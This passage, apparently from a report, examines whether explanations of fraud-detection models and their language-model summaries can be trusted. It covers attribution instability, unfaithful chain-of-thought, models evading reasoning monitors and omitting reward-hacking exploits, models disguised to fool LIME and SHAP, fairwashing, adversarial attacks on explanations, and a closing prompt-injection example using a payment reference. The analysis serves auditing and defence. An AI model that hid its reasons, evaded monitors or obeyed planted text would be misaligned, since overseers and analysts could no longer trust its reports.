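Here f(z) is the classifier's score for the altered copy z, and g(z) is the simple formula's estimate of that score. The weight π shrinks as z gets further from the original case x. Somebody has to choose how quickly it shrinks, which sets the size of the neighbourhood.

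The choice can reverse the answer. Suppose the bank's model takes the amount in pounds, and has learned that thieves seldom send more than £7,000 because the bank telephones customers about larger payments. With a new payee and a new phone, it gives these scores:

| Amount | Score |
|---|---|
| £2,000 | 0.60 |
| £4,000 | 0.71 |
| £5,000 | 0.765 |
| £6,000 | 0.82 |
| £7,000 | 0.875 |
| £8,000 | 0.30 |
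| £10,000 | 0.30 |

A straight line through the scores at £5,000, £6,000 and £7,000 rises by 0.055 for every extra £1,000. The best line through the scores at £2,000, £4,000, £6,000, £8,000 and £10,000, all weighted equally, falls by about 0.05 per £1,000. The analyst would therefore see the size of the payment presented as evidence of fraud if the summary used the narrow neighbourhood, and as evidence against fraud if it used the wide one. Each line is the best fit over its own range, but neither shows that the score drops sharply just above £7,000.

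LIME usually draws its altered copies at random, so two runs on the same transfer can also give different results. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) warns users not to overlook such sources of uncertainty. A summary that prints one LIME weight without a range leaves out this uncertainty.

### When methods disagree

Data scientists often run several explanation methods on the same prediction and get different answers. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists who used these methods at work, and 21 said they had often seen such differences. They worried most when methods gave different top features, ranked them differently, or differed on whether a feature raised or lowered the score.

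The team turned these complaints into measures. Feature agreement is the share of the top k features that two explanations have in common:

$$\text{feature agreement} = \frac{|\text{top}_k(E_a) \cap \text{top}_k(E_b)|}{k}$$

Suppose one method ranks the device, the payee and the amount highest, in that order, and another ranks the device, the hour and the payee highest. The two methods share two of their top three features, so their feature agreement is two thirds. Their rank agreement, which counts only features in the same position on both lists, is one third.

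Krishna and colleagues then compared six methods, including LIME and a version of SHAP. One test used a neural network trained on only seven features from the records of criminal defendants. For ten of the 15 pairs of methods, the two rankings were negatively correlated for some defendants, meaning that features near the top of one list tended to be near the bottom of the other. On a model that sorted news articles by topic, most pairs agreed on which word belonged in each of the top 11 positions less than a tenth of the time. Disagreement tended to grow with the number of features, which is a problem for a bank whose model has hundreds.

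On images, LIME and SHAP ranked regions of the picture similarly, with a correlation of 0.90. But Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad, which score individual pixels, had a correlation of only 0.001.

The two methods can disagree without either being wrong, because they measure different things. A Shapley value averages a feature's effect over every combination of the others, while LIME estimates the effect of changes near one case. But a summary usually prints the result under a heading such as "main risk factors", so the reader can't tell which of these it measures. Specialists have no settled way to choose between the methods either. Krishna and colleagues showed data scientists pairs of conflicting explanations and asked how they would resolve the conflict. In 86 per cent of responses, the data scientists either gave an arbitrary rule, such as trusting a favourite method, or said they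 had none.

*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training the model so that different explanation methods agree more about it. That would spare analysts some confusion, but two methods can agree because they share an error, so analysts would still need to test explanations against the model.

### Testing an explanation against the model

The most direct test is to remove the features that an explanation lists as important and see whether the output changes. In the invented transfer, replacing the new phone with a known one lowers the score from 0.82 to 0.30, so the phone mattered. Replacing the unusual amount with an ordinary one lowers it only to 0.60, and the model still holds the payment.

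Removing a feature can fail to reveal a real cause if another feature is enough to produce the same decision. Suppose a model holds any payment with either a reported payee or a blacklisted phone, and a transfer has both. Removing either one alone changes nothing, so we would wrongly conclude that neither mattered. Removal can also create records unlike anything in the training data, such as a mobile payment with no phone. The score may then change because the record is unusual, even if the missing feature didn't matter.

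A variant called Remove and Retrain deals with the strange records by retraining the model without the removed features. But this produces a different model, which may recover the lost information from a related feature, such as the phone's operating system. Krishna and colleagues add that people often need explanations for models they can't access and so can't retrain.

Another test is to scramble the model and check whether the explanation changes. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo et al., 2018) replaced the learned weights of image classifiers with random numbers, layer by layer. This destroyed what the networks had learned, so a faithful heatmap should have changed. Some methods produced nearly the same heatmap, which suggests that they were mostly tracing edges in the picture. The test is good at exposing such failures, but an unfaithful method can also pass it. For example,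 a program that used the weights only to seed a random pattern would pass, because new weights would give a new pattern.

Researchers can also plant a cause in a test model and check whether the explanations identify it. For example, a bank could train a model to hold every payment made between two and three in the morning, and the explanations should then mention the hour. This is the only one of these tests with a known right answer. But planted causes tend to be simple, and a method that finds one may still fail on a real model, where dozens of features interact. Passing the test also doesn't guarantee that the explanation will help anyone. In the hospital trial by Jabbour and colleagues, the heatmaps marked the bone that a biased model was using, but the clinicians still followed the model's advice.

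### The case for readable models

Rudin (2019) argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models* that we can avoid this problem in high-stakes decisions by using models that people can read directly. If a post-hoc explanation matched the model perfectly, it would be equivalent to the model, and nobody would need the original. An explanation that agrees with the model 90 per cent of the time is wrong the other 10 per cent, and the reader doesn't know which cases it gets wrong.

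The usual objection to readable models is that they are less accurate, and Krishna and colleagues write that complex models often outperform simpler ones. Rudin argues that the difference is often small or absent when the data come as a table of meaningful features. In one of Rudin's examples, a few rules about age, sex and past offences predict rearrest about as well as COMPAS, a commercial tool that may use more than 130 factors. The objection is stronger for images and text, where a single pixel or word means little on its own.

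Readable models also have drawbacks. Krishna and colleagues cite an experiment by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues in which supposedly interpretable models could make people worse at detecting and correcting a model's mistakes. A decision tree with hundreds of branches is too large for a person to follow in practice. If a rule is simple enough for an analyst to read, a thief can learn it too.

Fraud data come in tables, so a bank can train both kinds of model and compare the thefts each one misses. If the difference is small, Rudin's argument is persuasive, because the bank gets a faithful account of every decision without the tests above. The bank would still need those tests for the language model that writes the summary, since a short list of rules can't replace it.

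### Why written reasons can leave out the cause

A language model can write its reasons before or after it answers. Reasons written afterwards cannot have produced the answer, and the model may write whatever would make the answer look sensible. Reasons written beforehand, called a chain of thought or reasoning trace, seem more trustworthy because the model uses them when it answers, though other things also influence the answer.

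*Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) describes two paths by which a prompt can affect a model's answer. In faithful reasoning, the prompt affects the trace and the trace affects the answer. But the model still has access to the prompt when it writes the answer, so a fact in the prompt can also affect the answer directly. For instance, a fraud assistant could recommend a block because of the customer's age while its trace discusses only the phone.

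Models can also do useful computation that a reader cannot see in the text. *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026) gave models filler, which is meaningless text that adds computing steps but no reasoning. On one task, filler raised the accuracy of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 from 45.8 to 57.0 per cent, and that of Google's Gemini 3 Flash from 51.0 to 61.7 per cent.

*Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) applied the removal test to the reasoning traces of 16 models, deleting one sentence at a time. In general-purpose models such as OpenAI's GPT-5.4, fewer than 18 per cent of the sentences were necessary for the answer. Models trained to reason by reinforcement learning, a kind of trial and error with rewards, depended more on what they wrote. The spare-cause problem applies here too, because deleting a sentence may not change the answer if another sentence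 makes the same point.

### Planted hints

To test reasoning traces, researchers most often ask a model a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint added, such as a remark that a professor favours option C. If the model switches to C, the hint almost certainly caused the switch, and the researchers check whether the trace mentions the hint. The faithfulness rate is the share of these switches where the trace mentions it.

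Turpin and colleagues (2023) applied this idea to GPT-3.5 and an early Claude model in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. In some prompts, the correct answer to every worked example was option A. Cues like this lowered the models' accuracy by as much as 36 percentage points, and the models' written explanations gave other reasons for the wrong answers.

Chen and colleagues at Anthropic repeated the test in 2025 on models trained to reason at length, using six kinds of hint. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) summarizes the results. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning trace acknowledged the hint 25 per cent of the time and DeepSeek-R1's did so 39 per cent of the time. Unfaithful traces were longer than faithful ones, so length and detail are poor signs of faithfulness. When reinforcement learning rewarded models for exploiting hints, their traces mentioned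 the exploit less than 2 per cent of the time.

Young's own study tested 12 models with public weights, including DeepSeek-R1 again, on the same six kinds of hint. The models' rates of acknowledging the hints ranged from 39.7 per cent for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 per cent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. A model's family and training predicted its rate better than its size did. The percentages also depend on how the traces are classified, as three methods applied to the same 10,276 traces gave overall rates as much as 12.9 points apart.

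Another of Young's results matters more for a decision summary, because an analyst normally reads only the final answer and not the reasoning trace. A keyword search found acknowledgements in about 87.5 per cent of the traces but only about 28.6 per cent of the answers. Some of that gap may arise because answers are shorter, but the analyst would still miss most of the acknowledgements.

In a bank or a security team, the important cue is more likely to be somewhere in a record that the model looks up. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models*, tested how much the location matters. They gave 15 models from eight families evidence of a user's preferences, such as a political leaning. The evidence came either in the user's message or in the output of a tool, and either as a plain statement or as raw emails and notes from which the model had to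 infer the preference. They then counted how often an answer followed the preference without any sign in the trace that the model was tailoring its answer:

$$\text{unrecorded} = \text{share that follow the cue} \times (1 - \text{share of those whose trace records it})$$

If half of all answers follow the cue, and the trace records the cue in 40 per cent of those, then 30 per cent of all answers (0.5 × 0.6) follow the cue without the trace recording it.

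In all 15 models, the traces mentioned the tailoring less often when the cue came from a tool than when it came from a user message, and less often when the model had to infer the cue. The gap between user messages and tools ranged from 8 to 77 percentage points across models, and telling the models that someone would monitor their reasoning did not reliably close it. Political preferences are very different from evidence of fraud, so the gap may be a different size in fraud detection. But a model that triages alerts gets nearly all its evidence from tools, where these traces were least complete.

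*Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) found unfaithful reasoning without planting hints. In some cases, a model gave the same answer to two contradictory yes-or-no questions and justified each with different reasoning. *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs* (2024) reports a broader objection from Parcalabescu and Frank, who argue that existing tests measure whether a model's outputs are consistent, not how it works inside. Reasoning traces that score well on planted hints may therefore still omit other causes of the model's answers.

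Baker and colleagues, cited by Young, argue that traces may reveal a good deal of bad behaviour even if they don't mirror the model's computation. This works best when the model can't do a task without writing out the steps, but newer models can do more without them. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic found Claude Mythos 5.2 much better than its earlier models at solving problems without written reasoning.

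In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), OpenAI expects the trend to continue. The paper examines two indirect measures: how well models reason without a trace, and how much they can control what the trace contains. Better basic training improved reasoning without a trace, while reinforcement learning and training on text from other models could increase control over the trace. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra and related models could evade the monitors that read their traces, though mostly in tests where they were told to try.

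### Translating internal activity into text

If the written reasons are incomplete, we can also look inside the model. As a language model processes each word, it computes long lists of numbers called activations, which mean nothing to a human reader. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to turn them into prose.

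Their method uses two language models. One receives an activation and writes a description of it. The other sees only the description and tries to reconstruct the original numbers. With h for the activation and ĥ for the reconstruction, training reduces the average of

$$\|h - \hat{h}\|^2$$

A description that leaves out important information makes the reconstruction worse, so training favours informative descriptions. After training, the systems recovered 60 to 80 per cent of the variation in the activations.

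In one example, the researchers gave Claude Opus 4.6 a sum whose answer was 491 and asked it to use a calculation tool, which they had rigged to return 492. The model answered 491 without mentioning the conflict. The translated activations suggested that it had worked out the answer before using the tool and then relied on its own result, and a separate method of tracing causes inside the model supported this. The model's own figure was right in this case, but in a fraud summary the same behaviour could present a model's guess as the result of a search of the bank's records.

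The team also tested whether the descriptions capture what causes the model's output. Opus 4.6 was about to finish a rhyme with "rabbit", and the description of its activations mentioned rabbits. The researchers changed the rabbits in the description to mice, converted the edited text back into numbers, and used the difference to alter the model's activations. About half the time, the model's line then changed as intended, usually ending in "mouse" or "house".

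But Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the translator made false claims about the text the model had just read at a substantial rate, which did not fall with further training. Claims about broad themes were more reliable than claims about details, and claims that recurred over several neighbouring words were more likely to be true. The researchers could check these claims against the text, but they have no such record for claims about what the model was planning or suspected, which are the ones an overseer most wants to know about.

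The tools are nevertheless in use. Lindsey reports that Anthropic's interpretability team has turned from trying to explain neural networks fully to work that can improve safety within about 18 months, partly because models' written reasoning may become less revealing. Anthropic now runs production monitors based on tools that translate activations into text, but the team doesn't yet consider the tools reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. They also require access to the model's activations, which a bank usually lacks if it rents a language model from another company.

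## Can an explanation be trusted when its provider has something to hide?

Testing an explanation against a model works only if the tester can run the model, and if the model behaves the same way under test as it does at work. A provider with something to hide can interfere with both. Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022), in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, argue that nobody should rely on post-hoc explanations from such a provider. Their argument has four premises:

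1. The provider and the receiver have opposing interests.
2. A complicated model has no single correct explanation, so many different ones are defensible.
3. The provider chooses which one the receiver gets.
4. The receiver can't check that choice.

If all four hold, the receiver gets whichever explanation suits the provider.

### Where interests diverge

The standard example in this debate is a bank that refuses someone a loan. The applicant wants to know whether the bank discriminated, and the bank wants a decision that nobody can contest. Bordt and colleagues contrast this with a company that builds a skin cancer detector together with the doctors who will use it. Both sides want the tool to work, so the company benefits from explaining it well.

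A bank that buys a fraud model falls between these cases. The vendor also wants analysts to catch thieves, since the bank won't renew the contract for a model that fails. But the vendor's and the bank's interests diverge when the model is at fault. Bordt and colleagues treat the developer of a model and the organisation that uses it as one party, so their argument doesn't address this conflict.

According to *Manipulation Risks in Explainable AI* by Goethals, Martens and Evgeniou, a provider might choose explanations selectively to hide discrimination, shift blame for a mistake, promote a belief or make money. In fraud detection, shifting blame seems the most likely motive. After a payment is wrongly blocked, a vendor would rather point to the customer's unusual behaviour than to a fault in its own software.

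A long relationship may discourage the vendor from giving wrong explanations. Bordt and colleagues note that people who expect to keep giving explanations have a reason to give correct ones, because they would be trusted less later if they gave a wrong one. But this only works if wrong explanations are discovered.

### Choosing among correct explanations

A provider rarely needs to lie, because explanation methods often disagree and even a single method leaves the provider choices to make. Shapley values, for instance, depend on the reference payment. In the example so far, that payment has had a known payee, a known phone and a usual amount.

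Suppose again that the "new" phone is really the customer's old one, and that the vendor's software caused the mix-up. The vendor could compare the transfer with other payments from new phones and say that this is comparing like with like. Such a payment scores 0.25 if nothing else about it is unusual. Adding the new payee first raises the score by 0.35, and adding it after the amount raises it by 0.47, so the payee's share is now the average, 0.41.

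| Reference payment | New payee | New phone | Unusual amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing unusual | 0.273 | 0.323 | 0.123 |
| New payee only | 0 | 0.46 | 0.16 |
| New phone only | 0.41 | 0 | 0.16 |

Every row is a correct set of Shapley values, but the last row gives no weight to the phone, the feature the vendor got wrong.

Real models give a provider many more explanations to choose from. Bordt and colleagues found over 100 counterfactual explanations for each applicant in a German loan dataset with 20 features. In another test, two models agreed on 94 per cent of their predictions about diabetes patients, yet SHAP could produce a different explanation of the same prediction for each model. A provider can therefore change its explanations by switching to another model that performs about as well.

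Goethals and colleagues compared several counterfactual algorithms on one refused applicant in an Australian credit dataset. One algorithm changed only whether the applicant had a bank account, while another changed all 14 entries, including the applicant's sex. Some methods use random numbers, so a provider can rerun them until it gets an explanation that suits it. A lender could also give easy advice to applicants it likes and hard advice, such as doubling their income, to the others.

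Bordt and colleagues conclude that a complicated model has no "true internal reason" for a decision. This is convincing for attributions, since no fact about the model makes one reference payment the right one. It is less convincing for counterfactuals, because each is either true or false. For example, the transfer would have scored 0.30 if the phone had been known. The provider can leave this out, but anyone who can run the model can find it.

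Fixing the method in advance is a partial remedy, because the provider would still choose the model and could build one that fools the agreed method. Goethals and colleagues want governments to agree on which method suits which use, and in the meantime to make providers disclose their methods and settings. A bank could ask the same of its vendor and specify the reference payment in the contract, which would rule out the last row of the table.

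### A model that behaves well when examined

*Fooling LIME and SHAP* (Slack, Hilgard and colleagues, 2020) showed how a biased model can detect the artificial inputs these explanation methods use to test it, and hide its bias only on those inputs. Similarly, software in Volkswagen's diesel cars detected official emissions tests and turned on the full pollution controls only during them.

The altered records that LIME and SHAP send to a model often look artificial. One might describe a customer aged 19 who has held an account for 30 years. Slack and colleagues trained a second model to tell real records from altered ones, then combined it with a biased model f and an innocent one ψ:

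$$e(x) = \begin{cases} f(x) & \text{if } x \text{ looks like a real record} \\ \psi(x) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

A provider can hide a biased model by using it for decisions about real people while sending nearly all of the explanation method's queries to a second, unbiased model. The resulting explanation describes the unbiased model, not the one that made the decision.

The team made the biased models as extreme as possible. One labelled defendants high risk solely because they were African American. Another judged communities only by their racial make-up, and a third judged loan applicants only by gender. The first two columns of figures show how often the disguise kept race or gender from ranking first in the explanation. The last shows how often the model disguised against SHAP made the same decision as the biased one.

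| Data | LIME fooled | SHAP fooled | Same decision as the biased model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6,172 defendants | 100% | 84% | 91% |
| 1,994 communities | 100% | 100% | 75% |
| 1,000 loan applicants | 91% | 85% | 80% |

Models disguised against LIME made the same decisions as the biased ones every time. Disguising a model against SHAP made it reach the biased decision less often on real records. SHAP was also harder to fool when the innocent model used two features instead of one. The disguise then removed race as the top feature in the explanations for only 67 per cent of defendants and 71 per cent of communities.

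A disguise built for LIME did not work against SHAP, so an auditor benefits from using both, especially if the provider doesn't know which to expect. Changing LIME's settings did not help the auditor. If a model is crude enough to decide by race alone, anyone can detect this without an explanation by counting its real decisions by race.

### Fairwashing

A provider can also leave the model alone and look for a flattering description of it. Aïvodji, Arai and colleagues (2019), in *Fairwashing*, define fairwashing as "promoting the false perception that a machine learning model respects some ethical values". They wrote a program that searches for short lists of if-then rules that imitate an unfair model but look fairer than it is. It looks for lists that make this sum small:

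$$(1-\beta)\times\text{disagreement} + \beta\times\text{unfairness} + \lambda K$$

Disagreement is the share of cases where the rules and the model give different answers. Unfairness is the difference in how often two groups get the favourable answer. K is the number of rules. A larger β puts more weight on fairness and less on matching the model.

The team imagined a group of people who complain about a model's decisions and ask for a single explanation of those decisions. One model predicted income, with a gap of 13 percentage points between men and women. The program found rules that agreed with this model 90.8 per cent of the time but showed a gap of only 5.8 points. For a model that predicted reoffending, the program found rules that showed a racial gap of 8 points instead of the model's 17, though they matched only 74.8 per cent of its decisions.

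Explaining one decision at a time was even easier. The team built a separate explanation for each of 2,634 women whom the income model had rejected. With β at its highest setting, the program found rules for every woman that gave the same answer as the model and showed no unfairness among similar people.

An explanation can match a model closely and still hide much of its bias. Suppose a fraud model holds 20 of 100 transfers by foreign customers and seven of 100 by domestic ones, a gap of 13 points. The vendor explains the model with a rule that matches its decisions on all but seven of the 200 transfers. All seven are foreign customers' transfers that the model held and the rule would release. The rule agrees with the model 96.5 per cent of the time, but it shows a gap of only six points.

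Checking the match separately for each group would expose this rule, because it agrees with the model on 93 per cent of foreign customers' payments and 100 per cent of domestic customers' payments. But the vendor could instead choose a rule that releases four of the foreign customers' held payments and holds three extra domestic ones. That rule would match the model on 96 per cent of foreign customers' payments and 97 per cent of domestic ones, and would still show a six-point gap in hold rates. The reliable check is to ignore the rule and count the payments that the model itself held in each group.

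Aïvodji and colleagues first found that fairwashed rules fitted new people slightly less well than the people they were made for, which offered some hope of detecting such rules. But Aïvodji, Gambs and colleagues (2021) later found in *Characterizing the risk of fairwashing* that fairwashed explanations also work for people outside the original group and carry over from one model to another. They expect detection to be difficult in practice.

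### How a misleading explanation changes trust

In *How do I fool you?*, Lakkaraju and Bastani (2020) tested whether people believe deceptive explanations. Their participants were law students who all had at least some familiarity with US bail decisions. They first asked 47 students which facts about a defendant a model should and should not use. The students most often ruled out race and gender, and most often wanted the model to use earlier jail terms and missed court dates.

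The researchers then built a model that did the opposite, using race and gender and ignoring the jail terms and court dates. They also wrote three explanations of it, each agreeing with the model on more than 97 per cent of cases. Forty-one students saw either the model's own rules or one of the explanations, and said whether they would trust the model enough to deploy it.

| What students saw | Would deploy the model |
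|---|---|
| The model itself | 9.1% |
| Explanation with race, gender, jail terms and court dates | 10% |
| Explanation with none of the four | 70% |
| Explanation with jail terms and court dates only | 88% |

Each group had only about ten people, so 9.1 per cent is probably one student. Chance is still unlikely to explain a difference this large. The researchers had told everyone that the explanations showed correlations, not causes, but the warning evidently had little effect. However, the study measured willingness to deploy a model, not decisions about individual defendants.

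The explanations could match the model so well because facts about people are correlated. Lakkaraju and Bastani prove that an explanation can match a model's output in every case and still be based on the wrong feature. If all of a bank's foreign customers and none of its domestic customers had a certain type of account, a rule based on account type would perfectly match a model that used nationality.

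The remaining six students could ask the explanation software questions, such as how the model treated defendants of different races. Only one of them trusted the model. Six people is too small a sample to prove much, but the result makes sense, because the provider has less control over what the explanation reveals when the reader asks the questions.

### Catching a disguised model

An auditor can look for a disguise by checking whether the model treats similar records alike. Carmichael and Scheirer (2022), in *Unfooling Perturbation-Based Post Hoc Explainers*, assume that the auditor can send records to the model and see its decisions but can't see inside it. The auditor also needs a collection of real records. For any new record, the method finds the most similar real ones and calculates

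$$s = \frac{d_{\text{other}}}{d_{\text{other}} + d_{\text{same}}}$$

Here d-same is the distance to the similar records that got the same decision, and d-other is the distance to those that got a different one. If the distances are 1 and 4, s is 0.8, and the decision looks normal. If they are 4 and 1, s is 0.2, and the decision looks out of place.

The auditor compares the model's scores for real records with its scores for the altered copies that LIME or SHAP would send. An undisguised model should score an altered copy much like the real records around it. A disguised model switches to its innocent rule for the copies and gives many of them low scores. If the two sets of scores differ by more than a threshold, the auditor concludes that the model is disguised.

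The method detected every disguised model in the tests and raised no false alarms. For SHAP, any threshold from 0.00 to 0.12 achieved this. For LIME, the threshold had to lie between 0.11 and 0.12, because one honest model scored 0.11 and the least obvious disguised ones scored 0.12. The researchers could find that narrow range because they knew which models were disguised. An auditor has to choose a threshold without knowing this, so the LIME result is much weaker than it looks.

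Carmichael and Scheirer also repaired the explanations by throwing out altered copies that looked abnormal and making new ones. Race then reappeared among the main reasons for the defendants' scores. In one test on communities, the repair raised race only to second place.

Their method has practical limits. Real records can be expensive to collect, and a burst of queries may alert the provider, so they advise auditors to send queries slowly. They did not test a provider that uses the disguise only occasionally, and they cite an earlier finding that occasional manipulation is hard to detect.

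The correlated features in the bail study create a further problem. If nationality and account type always go together, only an artificial record can show which of them the model uses, and a disguised model is built to detect artificial records.

### What different kinds of access are worth

How much an auditor can find out depends on what the provider, or the law, lets her see.

| Access | What the auditor can do | What remains difficult |
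|---|---|---|
| Explanations only | Compare the reasons that different people received | The provider may have selected all of them |
| Sending records to the model | Test the explanations and measure how the model treats different groups | The model may detect the test |
| Logs of real decisions | Count decisions by group without alerting anyone | Groups may differ for legitimate reasons |
| Code, training data and the model | Look for a disguise, retrain the model and try other settings | The work takes many skilled people, and many design choices are defensible |

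Logs of real decisions are especially useful for detecting a model that hides its bias. A provider gains from a biased model only if it is biased on real cases, so the bias has to appear in the logs. The invented bank can use the logs it already has to count held payments by nationality, then compare similar customers to see whether something other than bias explains the difference.

Bordt and colleagues conclude that an examiner has no use for the provider's explanations, whether or not she can query the model. Without query access, she can't tell whether the explanations have anything to do with the model, and if she does have access, she should ignore them and test the model directly.

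This seems right for an auditor who wants to know whether a model discriminates, but it is too strong as a verdict on explanations in general. An analyst reviewing one transfer can't audit the model, and she can't learn from a count of last year's decisions whether to call the customer about the payee or the phone. She needs reasons for this case, and the auditor can check beforehand how often such reasons match the model. Carmichael and Scheirer add that explanation software can help expose a misbehaving model even when nobody trusts its explanations.

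Companies often refuse access to their models to protect trade secrets. *ExpProof* (2025) offers a way to check an explanation while the model stays secret. The provider first publishes a cryptographic commitment to the model and the explanation settings. The commitment reveals nothing about either, but the provider can't change them afterwards without detection. With each explanation, the provider sends a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that the provider did the calculation correctly but doesn't reveal the secret numbers in it.

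This would stop a provider from using one model for customers and another for auditors, or from changing the settings until they gave a better answer. It would not stop the trick Slack and colleagues used, because their disguised model is a single model. A provider could commit to it, run LIME on it exactly as agreed, and supply a valid proof of a misleading explanation. The proof also doesn't show that the agreed method or reference was a sensible choice. Commitments would work best alongside an audit of real decisions, because the auditor would know that the model she checked is the one still in use.

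### What European law requires

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions about them. Bordt and colleagues concluded in 2022 that this was not a general right to an explanation, and that the EU's Court of Justice would have to decide what the provision required.

The Court of Justice of the European Union answered much of this question in February 2025, in case C-203/22, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract worth €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment. The court ruled that she was entitled to a concise, easily understood explanation of the procedure and principles actually used to turn her data into that result, so a complicated formula would not be enough. It suggested that telling her how far different personal data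 would have changed the result might be enough.

The court made faithfulness part of the legal standard by asking for what was actually used. But its suggestion amounts to a counterfactual explanation, and a provider may have more than 100 to choose from. The provider could meet the standard with a true statement about the customer's income, without mentioning her postcode.

Under the ruling, a company can't refuse to explain just because the information is a trade secret. It has to show the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the two sides' interests and decides how much the customer may see. Someone other than the provider can then look at the evidence, but only if a customer has pursued a complaint that far.

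These rights cover decisions made solely by automated means. They may still apply to the invented bank, even though an analyst makes the final decision there. In a 2023 case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency, the court ruled that producing a score is itself an automated decision if the company that receives the score relies heavily on it. The more readily the bank's analysts accept the model's recommendation, the harder it is to argue that a person made the decision.

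The EU's AI Act adds three provisions for systems it classes as high-risk, including those that assess creditworthiness:

- Article 13 requires providers to make a system transparent enough for the organisations using it to interpret its output, and to supply instructions that cover its accuracy and limits.
- Article 14 requires that the people who oversee a system can understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias, and disregard or override its output.
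- Article 86 gives a person whom a decision seriously affects the right to a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision.

Article 13 comes closest to protecting an analyst from her own supplier, because it obliges the provider to inform the organisation using the system. Bordt and colleagues pointed out that the draft did not make clear whether anyone would have a right to an explanation, which Article 86 settles. But for most uses on the Act's high-risk list, the provider assesses its own compliance. The Act as adopted in 2024 lets market surveillance authorities see documentation and training data, and source code under stricter conditions. This is close to the fullest access in the table above, but the authorities can use it only if they have enough staff.

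Most of this is not yet in force. Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*, reports that Regulation 2026/1744 postponed the requirements for stand-alone high-risk systems, including Articles 13 and 14, by 16 months to 2 December 2027. High-risk systems built into regulated products have until August 2028. It is less clear whether the delay covers Article 86, which belongs to a different chapter and originally applied from 2 August 2026. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, gives 2028 as the year the Act takes full effect. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, considers the changes mostly cosmetic and says they merely bought the EU time.

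The delay makes little difference to a fraud analyst, because the Act's entry on creditworthiness makes an exception for systems that detect financial fraud. The Act also excludes systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes. A bank that wants to inspect its vendor's fraud model will probably have to negotiate that right in the contract.

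## How can an attacker turn the summary against its reader?

A bank that can inspect its vendor's model still faces outside attackers. They can change the record that the model scores, the documents that a language model summarizes, or the words that the analyst reads. A thief can change the record or the documents from a stolen account, but changing what the analyst reads requires access to the software between the model and the analyst's screen.

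### Changing the input

An adversarial example is an input changed too slightly for a person to notice, but enough to make a model give a different output. An attacker can also target the model's explanation. Vadillo and colleagues review attacks that change only the explanation, attacks that change the output while the explanation looks normal, and attacks that change both.

Explanations are easy to change because the surface formed by a complex model's scores has many sharp bends. Many attribution methods use the gradient, which measures how quickly the score rises as each input rises. A small change can carry an input across a bend, so that the score barely changes but the gradient points in a new direction. Vadillo and colleagues trace this common account of the problem to two 2019 papers, one by Ghorbani, Abid and Zou and the other by Dombrowski and colleagues.

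A very simple model shows the effect. Suppose it marks each payment from 0 to 1 for how unusual the amount is (a) and how unusual the hour is (h), and uses the larger mark as its score:

$$f(a,h) = \max(a,h)$$

A payment with marks of 0.82 for the amount and 0.81 for the hour scores 0.82, the higher of the two. Only the amount affects the score at that point, so a gradient attributes the whole score to it. If the thief sends the payment slightly later, the hour's mark and the score both rise to 0.83, and the gradient attributes the whole score to the hour instead. The bank still holds the payment, but the analyst will now ask about the hour rather than the amount, and the thief can say that he is travelling.

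Smoothing is a defence against this. Instead of using the gradient at one point, the bank averages it over n slightly altered copies of the input:

$$\bar{g}(x) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} \nabla f(x + \epsilon_k)$$

Here each ε is a small random change. If the changes move each mark by up to 0.1 in either direction, the amount gets about 55 per cent of the credit before the thief's adjustment and 45 per cent after it, so the explanation now shifts slightly instead of reversing.

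Smoothing makes the explanation steadier but a little less faithful, since the explanation then describes similar payments too. It also protects only against small changes. A thief can make any change that is easy for him, however large, such as waiting until noon, while an attacker who alters a photograph has to keep the change invisible. A feature such as "new phone" is either true or false, so it has no small changes to average over. Smoothing doesn't help either when the attacker changes the output and leaves the explanation looking normal.

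### What a person can catch

An ordinary adversarial example often fails if somebody checks the output. A driver who sees the car misread a road sign can take the wheel if there is time. Vadillo and colleagues ask which attacks could still work when a person sees the input, the output and the explanation.

| Output | Explanation | What the attacker gains |
|---|---|---|
| Right | Wrong | The reader acts on the wrong reason, or stops trusting a good model |
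| Wrong | Supports the wrong output | The reader has a reason to accept the mistake |
| Wrong | Fits both the right and the wrong output | Even an expert may accept the mistake |
| Wrong | Fits neither | Very little, because the mismatch is easy to notice |

An attacker can also exploit a mistake the reader has already made. If a doctor has misread a scan that the model classifies correctly, an attacker can alter the scan so that the model's output matches the doctor's mistake.

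Any of these attacks may work on a reader with no expertise. To fool a reader with some knowledge, the explanation has to fit the parts of the case she can recognize. Vadillo and colleagues argue that an expert will notice a wrong output or explanation unless the case is ambiguous.

Vadillo and colleagues offer this as a framework and did not test it on people. Its reassuring conclusion about experts fits photographs, where an expert can see the right answer, but most of a fraud analyst's cases are ambiguous. They themselves list banking and malware detection as fields where the user may have no expertise, because the criteria for a decision are secret or unknown.

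### Planting text in the sources

A language model receives its instructions and the material it works on as a single stream of text. Prompt injection exploits this by adding text that the model treats as an instruction. In indirect prompt injection, the attacker puts the text in a document, web page or record that somebody else's model will read later. At the invented bank, the customer fills in the payment reference, so a thief could use it to claim that branch staff have already checked the payment.

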